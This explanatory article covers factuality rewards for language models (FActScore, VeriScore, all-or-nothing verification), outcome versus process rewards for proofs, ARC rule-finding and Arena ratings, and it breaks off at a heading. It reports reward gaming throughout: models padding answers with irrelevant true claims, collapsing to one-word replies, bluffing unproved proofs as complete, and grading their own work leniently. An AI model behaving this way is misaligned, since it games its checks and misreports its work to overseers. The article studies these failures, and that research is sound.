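A grader can check a birthday against an answer key, but a biography may make thirty statements, some true and some false, and no key could list every acceptable one. Researchers therefore split a long answer into claims and check each one. Averaged over many answers, the scores work fairly well for comparing very different models. Training with these scores as rewards has reduced false claims in the developers' own tests, but answers stayed helpful only when another part of the training preserved their relevance and length. The first independent comparison of these training methods found almost no gain, though it used less training.

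### Checking an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by language models into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. It scored facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version.

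SAFE followed in 2024. It used Google Search, rewrote vague claims so that they made sense on their own, and dropped irrelevant ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted statements that nobody could check or would need to, such as "3.2 is a number". Their own method, VeriScore, has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists the claims that a reliable source could confirm. It skips advice, opinions and fiction.
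2. Each claim becomes a Google search, which returns up to ten results.
3. Another model labels the claim "supported" if the results back every part of it, and "unsupported" otherwise.
4. A formula combines precision, the share of claims with support, with recall, a measure of how much the answer said.

If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them have support, then

precision = *S*/*T*

recall = *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1

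F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where *K* is the number of claims expected in a full answer. Song and colleagues set it to the median number that the tested models made on that type of question. Here are three possible answers to a request for a biography of Marie Curie, with *K* = 20:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1@20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
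| Two facts about Curie | 2 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| Twenty claims about Curie | 20 | 16 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Two facts about Curie, 18 about Poland | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two-claim answer has higher precision than the twenty-claim answer, but it is too short for anyone who wanted a biography. F1@20 corrects this, but it also gives a perfect score to the answer that is mostly about Poland, because VeriScore doesn't check relevance. Song and colleagues left out a relevance check partly because the one in SAFE also discarded claims worth verifying.

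### Turning the score into a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a reward based on VeriScore. The original software took about two minutes to check an answer, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

They didn't expect precision to be enough. It is much easier for a model to state one fact correctly than fifty, so the safest way to raise precision is to say less. When they fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten responses to each prompt, the number of supported claims in its answers fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Rewarding the number of facts can instead lead a model to add correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about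 immigration law.

Their full reward is

*S*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* ln(1 + *S*) + *μW*

where *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance, and *λ* and *μ* set the weights of the last two. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

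| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
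| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with general statements that were true but not very relevant.

Rewarding precision alone didn't reduce the number of supported claims in this experiment, probably because of the 1 added to *T*. A single true claim scores 1/2 and ten true claims score 10/11, so the "precision" term already rewards some detail. This may be why the main model, in the fourth row, didn't need the detail term. It made 23% more supported claims than the original model, and its hallucination rate, here the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%.

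Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and testing, but with different models to extract and check claims. They also used a stronger judge for the win rate than for the reward. These precautions make it less likely that the model merely learned the quirks of one checker, but they can't rule out a weakness in the method itself, and no people checked the answers.

### An all-or-nothing reward

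Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. A verifier model compares the whole answer with passages from up to ten web pages. The answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. They trained Qwen3-8B this way and compared it with versions trained on other signals. The hallucination rate below is an average over two long-answer benchmarks, and AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge model compares answers for general helpfulness:

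| Training signal | Hallucination rate (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Preference pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| Judge's mark for overall quality | 65.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing check | 37.5 | 53.9 |

Rewarding the judge's score slightly increased hallucination, so rewarding general quality can't replace checking facts. The all-or-nothing reward reduced hallucination about as much as VeriScore did, with almost no loss of helpfulness. In biographies, the model mostly removed wrong claims. The number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

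Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the lack of partial credit, which gives a model less to gain from changing its style. But their description of the VeriScore reward doesn't include the relevance term that kept answers helpful in the Meta experiment. They also planned to stop training whenever the score on a general benchmark, such as AlpacaEval, fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so they may not have applied the rule to every version.

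An all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a two-claim answer passes 90% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36% of the time. The KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the model close to its starting point. With a weak penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

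The verifier checks only whether the retrieved pages contradict an answer. It therefore doesn't penalize true claims that the pages omit, but it doesn't penalize invented ones either. If none of the pages mentions where a minor politician went to school, a model can make up a school and still get a score of 1.

Other papers use more elaborate rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts prepared before training with rewards for general quality and format and a penalty for length. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards relevance, the share of claims that a judge considers checkable, and consistency with the model's own reasoning. *FARCA* (2026) links each verdict on a claim to the tokens that made the claim. It also weights the verdict by its estimated reliability, since a wrong verdict would otherwise train the model in the wrong direction.

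### Do the gains hold up elsewhere?

Most of these methods come with their own models, data and tests, which makes their results hard to compare. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) was the first independent attempt to reproduce five of them. The team could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and tested all the versions on the same prompts.

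FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers scored in advance, and KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions. FactGRPO is the team's name for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method. These are the results on 490 biographies. For the last column, a language model also removed claims that were irrelevant to the prompt:

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision (%) | F1@20, relevant claims only (%) |
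|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 3.6 |

The two-claim answer occurred in practice with FAITH, which had learned to reply in a word or a short sentence. It ranked first on precision while giving almost no information. FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in the last column is statistically significant but far smaller than the published improvement.

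This is weak evidence against the original FactGRPO result, because Amatya and colleagues ran only a tenth of the published training steps, adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and trained each method only once. They did find that a model can raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for all the methods that wrote long answers, so the short training run doesn't seem to have taught the model to exploit this loophole.

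Changing the scoring procedure often affected scores more than changing the training method. When the team checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. Choosing *K* from a different group of models changed F1@*K* by more than 10 points for identical answers.

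### Errors in splitting and in the evidence

Splitting an answer into claims doesn't give stable results. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. SAFE could split one sentence about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", which might count as four supported claims if the sentence is true.

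Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that winning a karate championship in 1968 solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search may confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other. VeriScore is designed to keep such claims whole, but long claims are harder to verify and more likely to be marked unsupported.

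VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive, so an unsupported claim may still be true. When people compared 320 claims with their search results, they found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and nine contradicted. About 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample were therefore inconclusive. One example was a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, on which Song and colleagues found no evidence either way after an extensive search.

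A model trained on these labels might learn to avoid claims that are hard to look up, such as interpretations and causal claims, and keep to facts found in an encyclopaedia. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw something similar in their VeriScore-trained model, which tended to write general statements that were trivially true.

### How well do the labels match human judgement?

To audit VeriScore, Amatya and colleagues had two team members label 300 claims without seeing its labels. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, and the two people matched each other on 78%. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If it accepts 50 out of 100 claims, these rates imply that about 66 of the 100 are supported.

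A checker's errors can cancel out in an average over many answers, but they can still distort the reward for a single answer. For each model, the best version of Min and colleagues' automatic checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score, partly because its mistakes on single facts cancelled out. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting false ones, so its average could be further off.

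Reinforcement learning compares a few answers to the same question. If each claim's true-or-false label independently has a 16% chance of being wrong, a 20-claim answer will have about three wrong labels, and chance will typically move its measured precision by about 8 points. Replacing one true claim with a false one moves it by only 5 points. Over thousands of answers, random errors mainly slow training down. Errors in a consistent direction, such as rejecting true claims that are hard to look up, train the model toward the wrong behavior however long training runs.

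### When the verifier shares the model's mistakes

A verifier that learned the same falsehoods as the model it checks may accept them. Both Chen teams used a verifier from the same family as the model they trained (Llama 3.3 70B for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3-32B for Qwen3-8B). Neither team measured how many mistakes the verifier and the trained model shared.

Older experiments suggest that models grade their own answers too leniently, and that giving them evidence reduces the problem. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies from memory, it estimated that 90.1% of the facts had support, while people found support for 58.3%. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 65.1%. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) report a similar test in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. OpenAI's InstructGPT graded its own answers to 301 questions and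 accepted 30 that people had rejected. GPT-4 accepted nine, but it was also a stronger model, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference. Both graders could see a reference answer, but the long answers contained extra details that the reference didn't cover.

### True claims that mislead

Even a perfect verifier would miss some misleading answers, because it checks only what an answer includes. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that Wikipedia supports almost entirely. The biography explains that she lost her place in the line of succession and that her half-brother became king, but not how she regained her place and became queen.

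Omissions can do more harm in other subjects. Suppose a model says, correctly, that 90% of patients who took a drug recovered within a week, but leaves out that 90% of those who took a placebo also did. VeriScore would count the claim as supported, and the all-or-nothing check would find no contradiction. A relevance judge would probably approve too, since the user asked about recovery rates.

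## Does rewarding correct answers produce human-like reasoning?

Rewarding correct answers affects the three kinds of human-like reasoning differently: checkable steps, human concepts and human answers. A mathematical solution can reach the right answer even if half of its steps are wrong, and in early 2025, models that excelled in contests with numerical answers wrote very poor proofs. DeepSeek later trained a model on grades for whole proofs, with much better results, and the best models of 2026 write nearly perfect proofs for school olympiads. On abstract puzzles, models often get the right answer through a rule that few people would use. On questions that people tend to get wrong, rewarding correct answers makes a model's answers less like theirs.

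### Two errors that cancel

Suppose that a shop raises the price of a £40 shirt by 25% and later takes 20% off the new price. Here are two attempts to work out the final price:

| Step | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of £40 | £10 | £8 |
| Price after the increase | £50 | £48 |
| 20% of that price | £10 | £8 |
| Final price | £40 | £40 |

The second attempt gets both percentages wrong, but the errors cancel. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps. Both attempts get an outcome reward of 1. If the process reward is the share of correct steps, the first attempt gets 1 and the second gets 0.5.

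Now suppose that the model makes two more attempts, each with one wrong step out of four and a wrong final answer. A training algorithm that subtracts the group's average would treat the four attempts like this:

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Minus the average | Process reward | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Two errors that cancel | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
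| One error | 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| One error | 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

With the outcome reward, the lucky attempt gets as much encouragement as the correct one. With the process reward, it becomes less likely.

Arithmetic errors seldom cancel, so over thousands of problems an outcome reward would mostly favour correct arithmetic. Shortcuts that usually work are a bigger problem. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A model that assumes the number keeps doubling gets the five-point question right and earns the full reward, even though the assumption fails at six points, which give at most 31 regions rather than 32.

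Process rewards have weaknesses too. Adding 16 correct but pointless steps to the second attempt would raise its share of correct steps from 50% to 90%. Somebody also has to judge the steps, because an answer key only lists final answers.

### What happened when people graded the proofs

By early 2025, leading models scored about as well as top human contestants on the AIME, an American school contest with numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether this success carried over to proofs. They gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and ran each model four times on every problem. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the solutions, with two graders for each problem. Each problem was worth up to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42.

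The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. Petrov and colleagues mention two exceptions, both from o3.

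Flawed logic was the most common failure. Models also treated crucial steps as trivial, or extended a pattern from a few small cases to all cases. Another error probably comes directly from the reward. Developers often train models to put the final answer in a box so that software can find it and compute the reward. Problem 5 was to find every positive whole number with a certain property. A model called QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers have it, but put only the number 2 in the box.

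The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from outcome rewards, because Petrov and colleagues tested finished models instead of training the same model with different rewards. USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so scores would probably have fallen even if the graders had checked only the final results.

Petrov and colleagues also tried using models as graders, which would make process rewards much cheaper. They gave each grader a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini still gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, compared with the experts' 0.9, so training a model on its marks would have rewarded bluffing. o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

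### Training a grader, then a prover

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a better grader and used its marks to train a model to write proofs. Mathematicians first marked a sample of machine-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then give a mark, with the reward

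1 − |grader's mark − expert's mark|

so a grader that gave 0.5 to a worthless proof would earn 0.5.

With this reward alone, the grader could give a bad proof the right mark for a fault it had made up, much as the judge models studied by Lai and colleagues gave correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore also trained the model to check the grader's reports. This check, which they call meta-verification, rates whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark. They multiplied the grader's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before.

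A grader can also be too lenient, so Shao and colleagues had theirs write several independent reports on each new proof. The second check then reviewed any faults the reports listed, and a proof got full marks only if no fault was confirmed. If a grader detects a particular flaw 30% of the time, a single report misses it 70% of the time, but eight independent reports all miss it only about 6% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the grader never detects. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking completely, and Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with those of experts.

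The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade its own work. If the response was in the right format, its reward was

0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark × quality of its self-assessment)

where the accuracy is 1 minus the gap between its own mark and the grader's. Here are the rewards if the quality of the self-assessment counts as 1:

| Grader's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
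|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it gives the proof 0, and nothing if it claims full marks. Suppose that a proof has probability *p* of being complete and is otherwise worthless. The model's expected reward is *p* if it claims full marks, and 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*) if it gives itself 0. Claiming full marks is better only when *p* is above 50%, the same threshold as in a factual test that takes off a point for each wrong answer.

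For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 reports on each, and improved the most promising ones over up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the best proof. The model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, which the models in Petrov and colleagues' test hardly ever did.

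These results show that a model can learn from grades for whole proofs, but they don't show how much the new reward contributed. Shao and colleagues didn't report results for a model that had the same starting point and search procedure but was trained with an outcome reward. Both contests also took place months before the paper came out, so solutions may have been in the training data.

### Graded proofs in 2026

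Newer contests give better evidence because the models can't have seen the problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes an evaluation platform called MathArena, reports that a later DeepSeek model using the DeepSeekMath-V2 procedure scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, which would have placed it among the top three contestants. The official jury marked its proofs. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. Models marked these proofs first, and people then reviewed all of them.

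The best scores rose from about 30% to 98% in a year, so these models were not permanently limited to poor proofs. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether process rewards, more outcome rewards or something else produced the improvement. Proofs also differ in how easily people can follow them. The human graders found GPT-5.4's proofs the clearest, while one open model's often left out important details and another's were long-winded.

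Model graders have improved but can still be lenient. GPT-5.4 scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%, the same as the human graders did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored it at 66.1%.

Models also still offer supposed proofs of false statements. BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's benchmarks, prompts models to prove results from recent mathematics papers that have been altered to make them false. A model passes if its answer is that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 37.7%. The other five models in the main comparison passed between 4.5% and 16.2% of the time. One possible reason is that contest problems ask for proofs of true statements, so models trained on them rarely have to check whether a statement is true.

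A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need for a grader, whether lenient or strict. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. This makes the process reward almost as reliable as an answer key, but formal proofs are much harder to write. In May 2026, the best models proved only 17.1% of 41 recent research results in Lean. They had a limited budget, and some of the results involved mathematics that nobody had formalised before.

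Reasoning steps are harder to grade outside mathematics. In Kohli, Zhou and colleagues' *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), a small model recommended what to do next for 40 real patients and explained why. Two doctors labelled the 305 parts of its explanations. Judge models that had done well on olympiad mathematics recognised only 4% to 41% of the parts that the doctors considered wrong, partly true or inconclusive. A process reward from such a judge would encourage a lot of bad medical reasoning.

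### Which rule did the model use?

A model can give correct, checkable steps without using the concepts a person would use. Researchers often study this with ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 simpler puzzles from the ConceptARC benchmark, each built around a concept such as "inside" or "above". The models had to give the rule as well as the finished grid. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that used the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

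The models usually received each grid as numbers, with an arbitrary code from 0 to 9 for each colour. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and take the second smallest. If the row is 2, 5, 8, the middle colour is 5, and Claude's rule also gives 5. If the row is reordered to 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule produced the correct grid in the actual test, so an outcome reward would have reinforced it.

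With text grids and programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids. That share was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the people saw coloured pictures and the models saw numbers. Somebody who saw only numbers might also look for numerical patterns. About 19% of the people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, but leaving those out raises the human figure only to about 9%.

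When o3 was given the puzzles as pictures, its share of correct grids fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often found the rule but failed to draw the correct grid. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability to find human concepts when they worked with text and understated it when they worked with pictures.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of these failures may be slips in applying the right rule. A model that knows the rule and applies it correctly to 95% of grids would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

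Another of their experiments suggests how developers could make correct answers a better sign that a model has learned the right rule. They trained a very small model from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3%, more than any of the large models they tested. Three examples may fit several rules, and more examples eliminate some of them. Similarly, a developer who rewarded a model only for solving ten varied grids would reinforce fewer accidental rules than one who rewarded it for solving one.

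Mondorf and colleagues also examined the numbers that the models use internally to represent each puzzle. They measured how often puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had representations closer to each other than to that of a puzzle with a different operation. For Qwen3.5-27B this reached 73.4%, where chance is 50%. When puzzles were instead grouped by ConceptARC's concepts, such as "inside", the figure was 64.5%. So the model seems to represent something general that different puzzles have in common, but it groups them more by what happens to the objects than by the benchmark's intended concepts.

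### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context.

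The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI had already complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness made an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work out each game afresh after every move and lose track of its earliest moves. With OpenAI's settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that the settings matter a great deal.

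ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard-harness score compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Mixing the two exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had published, used a different harness for each model, with 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

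Astra's results are good evidence that a model can work out new rules and use them efficiently. With OpenAI's memory settings and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median for people who completed the level, even though that median excludes those who gave up. The result also weakens the argument that models succeed only by repeating solutions from their training data.

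The score is much weaker evidence of whether Astra thinks about the games as people do, because it counts levels and moves. Astra's notes give some indication. Astra uses them to track objects, positions, rules and plans, which are all familiar concepts, but writes in a dense shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize gives examples of these notes but doesn't compare them with players' own descriptions of the games. It also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

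### Human answers, including the wrong ones

Psychologists have many questions that people reliably get wrong. For example, suppose a notebook and a pencil cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pencil. Many people say the pencil costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) reviews early research that gave models questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues, versions of GPT-3 tended to give that answer, as people do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoided it more often than people did, so the more accurate models answered less like humans.

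Other early studies in the review found that models, like people, judge an argument partly by its content. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because its conclusion is true.

Giving the same wrong answer as a person doesn't show that a model reasoned in the same way. A person may say 20p after a quick subtraction, while a model may be repeating a mistake from its training text. Mondorf and Plank concluded that the models of the time relied mostly on surface patterns. In another study they reviewed, GPT-4's judgements were close to people's overall, but it had trouble with cases where more evidence makes an argument weaker. For example, if crows and peacocks share a property, people think birds in general may have it. If rabbits have it too, that argument gets weaker, because the property may have nothing to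 do with being a bird.

Whether a model should give human-like answers depends on its purpose. If 60% of shoppers would say 20p and 40% would say 10p, a model meant to predict shoppers' behaviour should reproduce that split. Rewarding correct answers would train it to say 10p every time. To get a model that imitates people, the developer would have to score it against people's actual answers, including their mistakes.

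### Does the written reasoning show how the model got the answer?

A model that writes out its steps may have found the answer in some other way. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids followed from their stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. The stated rules are therefore a good guide to what the models produced, but not necessarily to how they produced it, since a model could have made up a rule to fit an answer it already had.

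Removing the reasoning is a more direct test. GPT-5.6 Sol played much better when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning helped. OpenAI also changed how it handled long conversations, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gain. But Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory settings when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", so it evidently didn't need a long written chain of thought for these games.

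Even when written reasoning helps a model, the model may not use it in the way a reader would understand it. Reading the text more carefully can't settle this. Kohli and colleagues' method, for example, checks whether each statement follows from earlier ones, so a consistent argument from a false premise can pass. The groupings that Mondorf and colleagues found inside models are closer to the computation itself, but they are only correlations. The team suggests altering a puzzle's internal representation, for instance by moving it towards the group for recolouring, to see whether the model then recolours objects.

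Process rewards could make written reasoning less informative. If a model is rewarded for steps that a grader approves of, it may learn to write those steps regardless of how it found the answer. This does no harm in a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. It matters more when a model recommends a treatment and its explanation leaves out what determined the recommendation.

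### Is human-like reasoning worth wanting?

If a model's answers are correct and people can check them, it may not matter whether it reasons like a person. A proof that passes in Lean is valid even if no mathematician would have thought of it. Beger and colleagues, who want models to grasp human concepts, accept that other ways of reasoning are sometimes better, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. Making Astra use as many moves as a typical player would not improve it, and a calculator that got the price of the pencil wrong, as people often do, would be less useful.

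This argument works when the check covers everything that matters. A Lean proof covers every case of the theorem, but a correct grid shows only that a rule worked once. When people can test only a few cases, a rule based on a familiar concept is easier to trust in the others, because they can see where it should apply and where it might fail. Anyone who read Claude's rule about the second-smallest number could predict that it would fail when the colours changed places, which they could not have learned from the correct grid.

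## What do models learn when people or other models are the judges?

Developers can't grade a condolence letter with an answer key or a proof assistant, so they ask people or judge models which of two letters is better. A model trained on these judgments gets better at winning comparisons. Its answers often become more useful as a result, but it may also learn to cater to the most common prompts, write in the style that judges rate highly, or flatter the user.

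### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, asks users to compare two models' answers rather than give each a mark. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that it would be difficult to get so many people to apply the same marking scheme. Users can vote for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes.

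A model's share of wins depends on its opponents, so the site can't simply rank models by how often they win. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single number for its strength. If the strengths of A and B are *a* and *b*, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

The site looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It used to calculate Elo scores, but Chiang and colleagues switched because the Bradley-Terry estimates have better statistical properties. The published ratings still look like chess ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

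probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

Suppose that A has a rating of 1500 and B has 1400. The lead is 100 points, and 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. B still wins more than a third of them. Much smaller leads can decide who is at the top of the leaderboard:

| Lead in points | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
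| Expected share of wins (%) | 51 | 57 | 64 | 76 | 91 |

The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if one number is enough to describe a model. If A is the best at coding and C is the best at poetry, the result depends on what people ask.

### Chasing the average

Liu and colleagues simulated what happens when developers care only about such a rating. They represented each model as a list of skill levels, and each prompt as a list of weights, adding up to 1, for how much it depends on each skill. One model's advantage over another on a prompt is the weighted sum of the differences in their skills.

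Suppose the prompts are, on average, 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% medical advice, and a developer can add one unit of skill to its next model. The average score rises by 0.5 if the unit goes into coding, 0.3 if it goes into writing and 0.2 if it goes into medical advice. Splitting it evenly gives 0.33. The developer therefore puts the whole unit into coding. The prompts are the same in the next round, so coding is the best choice again, however good the model already is at it.

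Liu and colleagues repeatedly added a new model, built from random improvements and chosen so that it ranked first. They ran this 32 times and used entropy to measure how evenly the models' ability was spread across skills. Entropy is highest when all skills are equal. With three skills, it is 1.10 for an even split and 0.64 for a split of 80%, 10% and 10%. Entropy fell steadily as the models specialised in whichever skill the first prompts happened to favour.

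In the simulation, adding new prompts made this worse when they were the ones that best separated the models, which is how the designers of the benchmark Arena-Hard chose theirs. Once models differ mostly in coding, coding prompts separate them best, so most of the new prompts are about coding too.

Real developers are unlikely to specialise this much. The simulation assumes that skills are independent and that a model can keep improving at coding indefinitely with the same effort, whereas real gains usually get harder and training on code may help with other tasks. Developers also look at other benchmarks. The simulation shows that a rating based on averages can narrow a model's skills, but it doesn't measure how much Arena has narrowed the skills of any real model.

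### A rating that ignores duplicates

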